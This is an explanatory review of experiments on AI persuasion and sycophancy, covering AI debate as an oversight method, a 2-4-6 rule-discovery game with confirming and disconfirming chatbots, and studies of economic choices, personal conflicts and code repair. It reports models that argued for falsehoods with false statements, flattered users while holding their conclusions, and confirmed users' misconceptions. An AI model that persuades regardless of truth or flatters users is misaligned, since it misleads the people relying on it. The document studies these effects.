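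The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all conversations, people ended up with the answer GPT-5 argued for 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the humans. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 won over 78% of people when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, while the human advisers won over 65% and 33%. Since about half of the people started out right, these rates imply that accuracy rose by 7 or 8 percentage points with GPT-5 and by about 16 with a human. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that GPT-5's greater persuasiveness made people more accurate.

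Some of the human advisers were assigned the answer they had chosen themselves, and others had to argue against it. The people they advised didn't know which advisers were sincere, and the sincere and insincere ones were about equally persuasive (50% and 48%). Sincere dissent worked better in Nemeth's experiments, but there people knew or could guess that the devil's advocate was playing a role. The insincere advisers here may have been safer to listen to. They persuaded 74% of people when their assigned answer was true and only 26% when it was false, compared with 56% and 43% for sincere advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to make a good case for something they believe is false. If so, a language model that can argue equally fluently for anything lacks a difficulty that helps protect listeners from false answers.

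Much of that fluency seems to come from the volume of text. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive, even when the experts picked their issues and prepared in advance. After coaching, the experts could match it only if it had to write at human speed and length. In Jones's experiment, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. A long, detailed reply may contain a fact the user needed, but it may equally be supporting a mistake. When the models in Jones's experiments had to defend a false answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations.

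These experiments probably exaggerate how easily an assistant could sway someone deciding what to do with her savings. Jones's participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers had picked questions that people found difficult. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't shown up in the real world. But a less persuasive assistant wouldn't necessarily be better. If it corrected half as many people and misled half as many, the break-even point would stay the same.

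### When the user challenges the assistant

In practice the assistant often answers first, and the user is the one who objects. Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this at Boston Consulting Group in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of its clothing brands a fictitious company should invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

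When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its conclusion. A consultant could easily have felt listened to without having changed anything. After that, GPT-4 used a wider mix of tactics, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

This looks like the opposite of the UNESCO test, in which models abandoned correct answers when challenged. Both are failures if the model would have responded the same way to a good objection and a bad one. But an assistant should hold firm when it is right, so the consulting study is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-4 was wrong. Downes (2026) doubts that the business case has a correct answer and points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. Accounts of the study's size also differ. *LLMs Are Manipulating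 Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) mentions 244 consultants, and the 72 may be those who tried to check GPT-4's work. A count of the model's tactics is also only indirect evidence about the consultants' decisions.

Jones's conversations do have right answers, and they show that a model's concession can be informative. The models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. A user who got a model to concede could therefore be almost certain that she was right. But concessions were too rare to protect many people, and GPT-5 didn't concede once in 702 conversations.

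Jones and colleagues also found that models that flattered the person in their opening message were more likely to win the argument, although the researchers didn't assign the flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. Training a model to disagree more may therefore not stop it from flattering people.

### Politically slanted assistants

An assistant with a political slant has a side but no particular answer to defend. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomized trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a politically slanted or a neutral version of GPT-4o. People with the slanted version did better, were more engaged and showed less bias in their evaluations than those with the neutral one. The benefits were larger when they encountered views opposed to their own.

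The suggested explanation is that a neutral assistant encourages people to accept what it says without thinking. If that's right, the benefit may come more from a slant that people notice than from opposition. An assistant that openly shared the user's politics might also keep her alert, though perhaps less so.

People underestimated how much the partisan assistants had helped and overestimated how much the neutral ones had, so their trust was a poor guide to which assistant improved their work. These misjudgments disappeared when people had two assistants whose leanings lay on either side of their own view. The abstract doesn't give the size of any of these effects, so it's hard to judge whether the improvement would be worth the loss of trust.

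### Hearing both sides argued

AI safety researchers have studied a stricter version of the two-assistant arrangement, called AI debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that a falsehood is harder to defend when an opponent can expose it. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

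In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds of argument, and then judged it again. People could question the advisers, which ran on GPT-4o and could cite scientific sources. The researchers ran 448 sessions with two debaters and 448 with a single adviser.

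Among people with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a lone adviser. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% after a debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% after a lone adviser. For sceptics, the difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

The lone adviser sometimes argued for the answer the person had already given and sometimes against it. Separating these two kinds of session shows what went wrong. The last two columns are calculated from the numbers that Rahman and colleagues report.

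| What the person heard | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 63.2% → 70.1% | 45% | 15% |
| Only their own side | 60.0% → 61.3% | 19% | 10% |
| Only the opposing side | 62.8% → 58.7% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row shows unconditional pushback, which corrected more of the wrong answers than debate did but also led people to abandon half of their right ones. There were corrective revisions in 62 sessions and harmful reversals in 71. These figures suggest that people mostly gave in too easily, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made people resist.

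The damage was mainly to people with mainstream views. When the lone adviser opposed them, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, while the sceptics' rose from 59.8% to 65.4%. Both groups gave up wrong answers at about the same rate, but the mainstream group abandoned 61% of their right answers and the sceptics 39%. When the adviser agreed with them, the mainstream group's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.3% to 59.5%, and the sceptics' rose from 58.8% to 63.2%.

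Debate helped mainly by preventing harmful reversals. Among people with mainstream views, debate and the lone adviser each led to a corrective revision in about 15% of sessions, but harmful reversals occurred in 8.6% of sessions with debate and 22.9% with the lone adviser. The likely reason is that a person who was right always heard someone defend her answer in a debate, and may have learned better reasons for it than she started with.

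Debate also left people with more realistic confidence. Rahman and colleagues calculated Brier scores from how sure people were of their final answers, and found a score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a lone adviser. The lone-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 people would have got by always saying they were 50% sure.

Balance may not explain all of debate's advantage over a single adviser. People in a debate heard from two advisers instead of one, so they probably got more information. A single adviser assigned a side at random is also worse than a real assistant should be. An assistant that gave informed pushback might do better than these debates if its own assessments were accurate enough.

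### A second debate experiment

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used newer models as debaters and less familiar topics. In their experiments, 507 people judged statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters and the lone adviser ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each person judged only one case, so earlier debates couldn't affect the result.

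Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a lone adviser. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern, but the comparison between the two formats is weaker than it looks. The people who saw a debate started 10 percentage points lower, so they had more mistakes to correct, and because they were wrong more than half the time, even random changes of mind would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. The groups also seem to have been small (about 92 and 80 people, judging by the percentages), so the final gap of 9 points could easily be chance.

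Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something general from a debate or only decided which side was right, by asking some of them about a related statement on the same subject. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change too small to distinguish from no effect in this sample. So a person might correctly conclude from a debate that an old policy had restricted supersonic flights, but still get other questions about supersonic aircraft wrong.

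The largest improvement came from combining several people's judgements. In groups that watched a debate and then took a weighted vote, with some people's votes counting more than others', accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This method did better than the other group methods, including deliberation, but it is of limited use to someone consulting an assistant alone.

Carro and colleagues point out that earlier research on debate had mixed results. Debate did better than a lone adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When they had no such advantage, judges who watched a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. Debate may therefore work largely because it gives the judge missing facts from both sides. An assistant could do that without a debate, for example by giving the would-be investor the best evidence for and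 against her friend's restaurant. Neither Rahman's experiment nor Carro's compared debate with such a neutral summary.

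## A rule-discovery game that compared opposition with independent evidence

An adviser can also present evidence regardless of what the user believes, which the debate experiments didn't test. Batista and Griffiths tested this in February 2026 with a game in which 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. One chatbot showed people examples that fitted their latest guess, another showed examples that contradicted it, and a third drew examples from a list unrelated to the guess.

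### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The game is a version of a classic psychology experiment from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a simple rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set followed the rule, and asked them to announce it only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students got it right on their first announcement, and most of the others announced something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos.

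One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four followed Wason's rule, and she guessed that the rule was that each number was two more than the last. Her tests couldn't reveal the mistake, because any set that goes up in twos also goes up, which was all Wason's rule required. She needed a set that broke her rule but still followed Wason's. She announced four wrong rules, some of which repeated the same idea in different words, before she tried 1-4-9 and found the answer.

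Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, dispute the common reading of this experiment as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They argue that people usually test a rule on cases where they expect it to hold, and that this is often sensible. This strategy fails in Wason's task because people's guesses are narrower than the true rule. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", the student would have discovered her mistake as soon as she tried 1-3-5.

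### Five chatbots

In Batista and Griffiths's game, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated how likely they were to be right from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again. There were three rounds, so each person saw only two sequences besides 2-4-6. Participants couldn't propose their own sequences, so someone who believed the rule was "numbers that go up in twos" couldn't test it with 1-3-5 and had to rely on the sequences the chatbot showed her.

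The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot.

| Version | How it chose sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even sequences | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the person's guess but follow the true rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
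| Confirming | To fit both the person's guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% |

For a person who guessed "increases by 2", the confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming one 2-8-14.

The clearest result is the 23.6-percentage-point gap between the random and default versions (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned this comparison, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance. They don't report a test of the 15-point difference between the random and disconfirming sequences. With about 100 people in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so it is probably real too.

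The evidence that contradiction helped is much weaker. The disconfirming chatbot's advantage over the confirming one was 5.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .14). Its advantage over the default chatbot was 8.2 points, which was significant only on the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = .043).

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 points as equivalent, a generous margin for rates of 5.9% and 8.4%. They suggest that an ordinary model may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or may have learned in training that people reward agreement. Language models may also have a confirmation bias of their own, which *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tries to measure and reduce using the same kind of task.

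Praise did not seem to make people worse at finding the rule. People with the agreeable chatbot found it slightly more often than those with the default one, though that difference may well be due to chance. In this game, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's tone.

### Confidence and drop-out

The groups' ranking by change in confidence was nearly the reverse of their ranking by success. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one, whose users were the most likely to find the rule. Much of this loss was appropriate, since most people in every group were wrong. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming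 one.

In the random group, 16.1% of people left the game without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The random sequences may have baffled people so much that they gave up. If so, the 29.5% success rate is too high, because it leaves out people who were probably failing. But even if everyone who left the random group had failed, about 25% of the people assigned to it would have found the rule, which is still well above the rate for any other version.

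### Why examples that fit a guess can mislead

Batista and Griffiths had predicted that fitted examples would raise confidence without helping people find the rule. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new belief in a rule ∝ old belief in it × probability of the example if the rule is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The formula favours narrow rules. Each sequence has a one in ten chance of coming up under a rule that allows ten sequences, but only a one in a thousand chance under a rule that allows a thousand. An example that fits both rules is therefore a hundred times more probable under the narrow one.

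Suppose a user is considering three rules: consecutive even numbers, even numbers in increasing order, and any even numbers. She thinks all three are equally likely. The rules allow 10, 100 and 1,000 sequences respectively (invented counts), and each wider rule allows every sequence the narrower ones do. She mentions consecutive even numbers, and the chatbot replies with an example that fits. The odds she gives the three rules are now 1/10 to 1/100 to 1/1,000, so she is about 90% sure of the narrowest. A second such example makes her about 99% sure. If the true rule is "any even numbers", she is now almost certain of a false rule, even though she has seen only true examples and reasoned correctly from them.

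She wrongly assumes that the chatbot picked its examples without regard to her guess. If it had, and the widest rule is the true one, 900 of the 1,000 sequences it might have shown her would fit neither narrower rule. Any one of those, such as 40-12-26, would have ruled out both.

The argument also applies to users who happen to guess right. Suppose the true rule is the widest of the three, equal numbers of users name each rule, and the chatbot shows each user one random example that fits the rule she named. The table shows the users' average beliefs afterwards.

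| Rule the user named | Belief in the rule she named | Belief in the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive even numbers | 90% | 1% |
| Increasing even numbers | 83% | 8% |
| Any even numbers (true) | 91% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 33% |

Everyone started with a belief of 33% in each rule. Now they are all much surer of the rule they named, but the average belief in the true rule is still 33%. The average stays the same whenever users name each rule as often as the evidence so far makes it probable, because the examples they receive, taken together, are then exactly the mix they already expected. Those examples contain no information about the world that wasn't already in the users' guesses, so on average they can't bring anyone closer to the truth.

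Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, applied similar reasoning to longer conversations. They simulated 100-round exchanges between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always made up whatever would best support the user's latest opinion. A chatbot that could only state true facts, but selected the ones that suited the user, misled fewer people than one that could make things up, but more than the impartial chatbot.

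In these simulations, a chatbot that made up claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled users less often than one that made up claims to please them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Warned users were more vulnerable to true claims selected to please them than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulated users were ideal reasoners and the researchers chose the parameters, so the results show that selection can mislead careful people, but not how often it does.

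Real people can also resist or ignore this kind of evidence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a study of economic choices, cites Batista and Griffiths as evidence that AI may heighten confirmation bias, but says its own results should ease that worry.

### Why contradiction did worse than chance

The Bayesian argument explains why the confirming chatbot did badly, but not why the disconfirming one did worse than a random list. An example that contradicts a wrong guess should be useful. Batista and Griffiths write that random sequences made people deal with numbers that violated their expectations, but contradictory sequences do that too. The game wasn't designed to find out why, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

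The contradictions may have been too small. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2", but it suggests "even numbers that go up by equal steps", which is also wrong. In the example with three rules, a sequence that breaks only the narrowest rule leaves the user about 91% sure of another wrong rule, the middle one. The next sequence would then be chosen to contradict her new guess, but the game ended after two sequences. Wason's students were slow to abandon a rule. After he told them it was wrong, the next set they proposed still fitted it in more than half of cases.

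Research on how people form guesses is consistent with this. *Generation of hypotheses in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Cherubini, Castelvecchio and Cherubini, 2005) starts from the theory that people build their guesses from regularities shared by the sequences they have seen. For example, 2-4-6 and 2-8-14 both start with 2 and go up in equal steps, whereas 2-4-6 and 40-12-26 have little in common except that all the numbers are even.

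*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) describes experiments by Gale and Ball that show how much the choice of a contrasting example can matter. The rule was Wason's original one, that the numbers increase. People saw 2-4-6, which followed the rule, and one set that broke it. About 75% succeeded when the contrasting set was 6-4-2, which differs from 2-4-6 only in its order, compared with about 34% for 9-8-1 and about 20% for 4-4-4. So a contradiction helps most when it points to the feature that matters. The set 9-8-1 differs from 2-4-6 in more ways than 6-4-2 does but helped less, which counts against the idea that the best examples are those that break the most patterns.

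People may also have read the chatbot's sequences as hints. In *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All*, Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens tested 58 students. Half got 2-4-6 from the experimenter, as usual, and half saw it come up on a rigged slot machine that seemed to produce random numbers. In the slot-machine group, 55% found the rule on their first announcement, compared with 24% of the others. Students who thought someone had chosen 2-4-6 for them apparently assumed its obvious features were clues. If Batista and Griffiths's participants made the same assumption, the neat pattern in 2-8-14 would have misled them, whereas an irregular sequence would have given them fewer false clues. However, a chatbot presented the random sequences too, and the participants had no obvious way of knowing those sequences were random.

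The disconfirming chatbot's instructions also became impossible to follow once someone guessed the correct rule, "all three numbers must be even", because no sequence of even numbers contradicts it. A person who expected to learn something from each new sequence might have taken whatever the chatbot showed next as a reason to change her mind.

A chatbot that chose at random from all the sequences that contradict the guess could separate some of these explanations. In the example with three rules, 990 sequences contradict the narrowest rule, and 900 of those also eliminate the middle one. If people did as well with this chatbot as with the random list, the problem would be how the disconfirming chatbot picked its contradictions. If they still did worse, the problem would have more to do with being contradicted every time.

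### Independent evidence outside the game

If the woman deciding whether to invest in her friend's restaurant sounds keen, a sycophantic assistant might tell her about three restaurants that made their investors rich, and one that always opposes her might choose three that went bankrupt. All six stories could be true, but neither set would help her much in judging her chances, because her attitude determined which stories she heard. An assistant giving independent evidence would pick cases by a rule that doesn't depend on her view, such as the last twenty restaurants to open in the area, and tell her what happened to each. If most of them closed, that would count against her plan, even though the assistant hadn't set out to oppose it.

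This is harder than it was in the game, where Batista and Griffiths knew the rule and could draw random examples that followed it. An assistant can draw only on restaurants that someone has written about, and people may write more about the successes. It also has to choose which restaurants count as similar, and that choice could favour one side even if the assistant never learns which side she is on.

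The game was short and artificial. The median participant finished in under five and a half minutes, was paid $1.10, and had no reason to care what the rule was. With more rounds, people using the disconfirming chatbot might have caught up by eliminating one narrow rule after another. A language model graded the answers and marked "any three numbers" wrong, although no sequence of even numbers could have refuted it. Even with the random list, about 70% of the people who gave a final answer got it wrong.

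The chatbot's instructions were to oppose people with examples instead of arguments, which is the biggest difference from ordinary pushback. A sequence that follows the true rule but breaks a person's guess proves the guess wrong, and no such sequence exists if the guess is right. Arguments lack this safeguard, and Jones's advisers used them to talk people out of correct answers. Opposition therefore had an unusually good chance to help in this game, but it still did worse than examples chosen without regard to what people thought.

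## Thirty decisions made with a sycophantic chatbot or none

Everyone in the number game worked with a chatbot, so its results can't show whether a chatbot that confirms people's guesses is worse than no chatbot. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, they had 1,510 American adults make some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to a more sycophantic one.

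The experiment used 30 tasks, nearly all of those in an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick the ones most likely to give a particular result. Seven of them, such as working out a tax bill, had a correct answer. In others, people divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Real money was at stake in 24 of the tasks. Each person did ten tasks in about an hour.

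In one task, the dictator game, participants had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger. Whatever they sent doubled, but it had a 10% chance of getting lost. After reading the rules, they clicked one of two buttons to show whether they were leaning towards sending little or nothing, or a substantial amount. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. A ready-made first message to the chatbot described the task and stated their leaning, and most people sent it unchanged.

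The baseline chatbot was instructed to do little more than hold a short, friendly conversation. The more sycophantic version was also told, in one extra sentence, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Both versions ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or its newer GPT-5.2.

The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 54 other models. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about two thirds were slightly less one-sided than the baseline.

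### How the study measured polarisation

If a sycophantic chatbot makes people more extreme, those leaning towards generosity should send more after talking to it, and those leaning the other way should send less. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured polarisation as the gap between the two groups' average choices.

Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards giving send $2.00 on average and the others send $1.00. After a chat, the averages are $1.90 and $1.10. (These numbers are invented.) The change in polarisation is the effect of the chat on the first group minus its effect on the second:

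(1.90 − 2.00) − (1.10 − 1.00) = −0.20

The gap has shrunk by 20 cents. Other tasks used hours or percentages instead of dollars, so the researchers divided each result by the standard deviation of the choices people made without a chat. If that standard deviation was $1 here, the chat reduced polarisation by 0.20 standard deviations.

### What the chatbots changed

The table shows the differences from deciding without a chat, in standard deviations.

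| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Confidence in the final choice on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |

The baseline chatbot drew people's choices together, closing about a fifth of the original gap. The estimates showed the gap narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, though often not by enough to rule out chance. The overall figure of 0.22 may be slightly too high because three of the tasks offered only two options, and when people can only keep their choice or switch, even random switching narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with how sure people were, the overall effect fell to about 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21).

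Making people's choices more similar isn't a benefit in itself, because someone who was right to send a lot gains nothing from sending less. The seven tasks with a correct answer provide better evidence that the baseline helped. On those tasks, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with using no AI, which is a modest improvement.

The baseline chatbot drew the two groups' choices closer together. Making it more sycophantic removed almost all of that effect, but did not push the groups further apart than they were without a chat. The more sycophantic chats lasted just as long as the baseline ones, so extra time to think can't alone explain the baseline chatbot's effect.

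The sycophantic chatbot's effect on accuracy is less clear. In the simple comparison, it reduced errors by 0.10 standard deviations, nearly as much as the baseline chatbot. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between tasks, the reduction was only 0.04 and could easily be due to chance, while the baseline chatbot's reduction stayed at 0.12. The difference between the two chatbots was not significant in either analysis (p = .54 and p = .09), so the extra sycophancy may have removed most of the gain in accuracy or hardly any of it. Neither analysis suggests that the sycophantic chatbot made people less accurate than they were on their own.

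On tasks without a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence in their final choice more than the baseline did. It also widened the gap in confidence between the two groups, because each became surer of its original direction. However, people didn't act on their leanings any more strongly.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, to predict these results. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the baseline chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would polarise choices. Only six correctly predicted that the chatbot would bring choices closer together even though its sycophancy had the opposite effect.

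Participants also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they don't suggest that people wanted more validation than the baseline offered.

### Why an agreeable chatbot can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline helped because it gave people information as well as agreeing with them. In one task, three strangers each decide how much of their $3 to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth before they divide it equally. One sample conversation involved a participant who was leaning towards contributing little. The baseline chatbot sympathised, but added that everyone ends up with less if they all hold back. It also calculated that each dollar contributed would return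 40 cents to the participant, although the group would gain. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic version, which reassured them without doing any calculations, and contributed nothing. Two conversations can't show how typical this was.

People who lean one way have probably already thought of the reasons to. If a chatbot gives them five arguments for their leaning and three against, roughly the baseline's ratio, they may therefore learn more from the three against. Similarly, an assistant could gush about the restaurant investment and still mention the liability clause.

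The content of the chats seems to have mattered more than their tone. The share of arguments that favoured a person's leaning predicted her final choice better than how much the chatbot agreed with her, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This fits the number game, where the choice of examples mattered more than praise. An assistant might therefore avoid much of the harm of sycophancy by raising the strongest argument against a plan, without having to oppose it.

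### What the group without AI adds

Conlon and Schwardmann found that neither chatbot polarised people compared with deciding without a chat. Choices were about 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the baseline, so without the no-AI control they might well have concluded that sycophantic AI polarises people. Extra sycophancy made the chatbot less useful, but not clearly worse than no chatbot. The comparison with no AI matters little to a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant, but a great deal to a user who has only the sycophantic one.

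However, Conlon and Schwardmann didn't tell any of their chatbots to disagree, so their results show that sycophancy can weaken the benefit of advice but don't show that opposition would strengthen it. If less sycophancy draws choices together, opposition might draw them closer still and improve them further. But a chatbot that argued against every leaning could also push people too far, so that those who had sensibly leaned towards saving put too much into stocks.

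### Quarrels, politics and faulty code

Other experiments have found that sycophantic chatbots do harm. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which adds a third experiment to the two in the 2025 preprint. The paper is about conflicts between people, such as a quarrel with a friend.

In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined being in a dilemma taken from a Reddit forum, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.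 The table shows the difference in ratings between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the supposed author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after disapproving replies and 50% after sycophantic ones.

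The first two experiments varied a reply's stance separately from its other features. Neither rating changed detectably when the wording was warm and human-like rather than neutral and machine-like, or when people were told that another person rather than an AI had written the reply. This suggests that criticism is not much easier to accept from software, although participants were judging an imagined dilemma and the supposed human was a stranger.

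Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments on political conversations with chatbots in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The experiments included 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, people who talked to chatbots instructed to validate them became more extreme and more certain than people who talked to ordinary chatbots or were in a control group. The people who talked to validating chatbots also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

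The effect of the disagreeing chatbots is less clear. Particle.news reports that they didn't make people's views less extreme, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann write that chatbots instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes shifted attitudes, and that standard models had no effect.

The smallest study, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), had the largest difference in performance. In it, 24 undergraduates were asked to repair two programs that learn from data to make predictions, such as which people have high incomes. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. Each student worked on one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each.

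With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The difference is large but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points. Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions that contained a misconception, and relied on both about equally often. One student said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". But the sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm the misconception, so students spent more of their time following bad advice when they used it.

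Bo and colleagues also had the students rate, before and after the chat, how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. Students became less sure of their wrong beliefs after using the less sycophantic chatbot, but not reliably so after using the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed their confidence in beliefs that were already right, so there was little sign of students abandoning correct beliefs. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ detectably between the chatbots, which suggests that the corrections changed how sure students were more than whether they judged a statement true or false.

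The less sycophantic chatbot came close to giving informed pushback. It had unusually good information because a separate model that knew the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to whichever chatbot the student was using. The less sycophantic one corrected them without special instructions. An assistant without access to the solutions would miss some mistakes and object to some correct ideas. Even good corrections sometimes failed. One student thought that a program with only six inputs couldn't be overfitting, which means fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

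### Why the studies disagree

The studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | What it measured | What it compared sycophancy with | Result of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices in 30 economic tasks | No AI | No polarisation, and better accuracy with the baseline |
| Cheng and colleagues | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | An AI that disapproved | Surer of being right, less willing |
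| Rathje and colleagues | Political attitudes and certainty | Ordinary chatbots and a control condition | More extreme and more certain |
| Bo and colleagues | Success at repairing programs | An AI that corrected mistakes | Much less improvement |

The comparison group explains part of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues had no group that thought about the conflict without AI. In the live chats, people rated how right they were at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic version and 4.2 after the disapproving one. People who talked to nobody might have given themselves 4.2, in which case sycophancy caused the whole difference, or 5.2, in which case the disapproval did. Cheng and colleagues warn that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but their experiments can't test this. They considered neutral replies as a baseline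 and found that people often took them as approval. A group that received no reply would avoid this problem.

The real conflicts in the live chats also had no independent judge of who was right, whereas Reddit users had judged the imagined dilemmas. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a disapproving chatbot could have talked them into apologising anyway. In those cases the sycophantic chatbot would have given the better advice.

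Bo and colleagues had no group without AI either, but the unrepaired program is a partial benchmark. Students with the sycophantic chatbot finished with programs that were not reliably better than the ones they started with. This doesn't show that the chatbot held them back, because students working alone might also have made no progress, or might have broken something.

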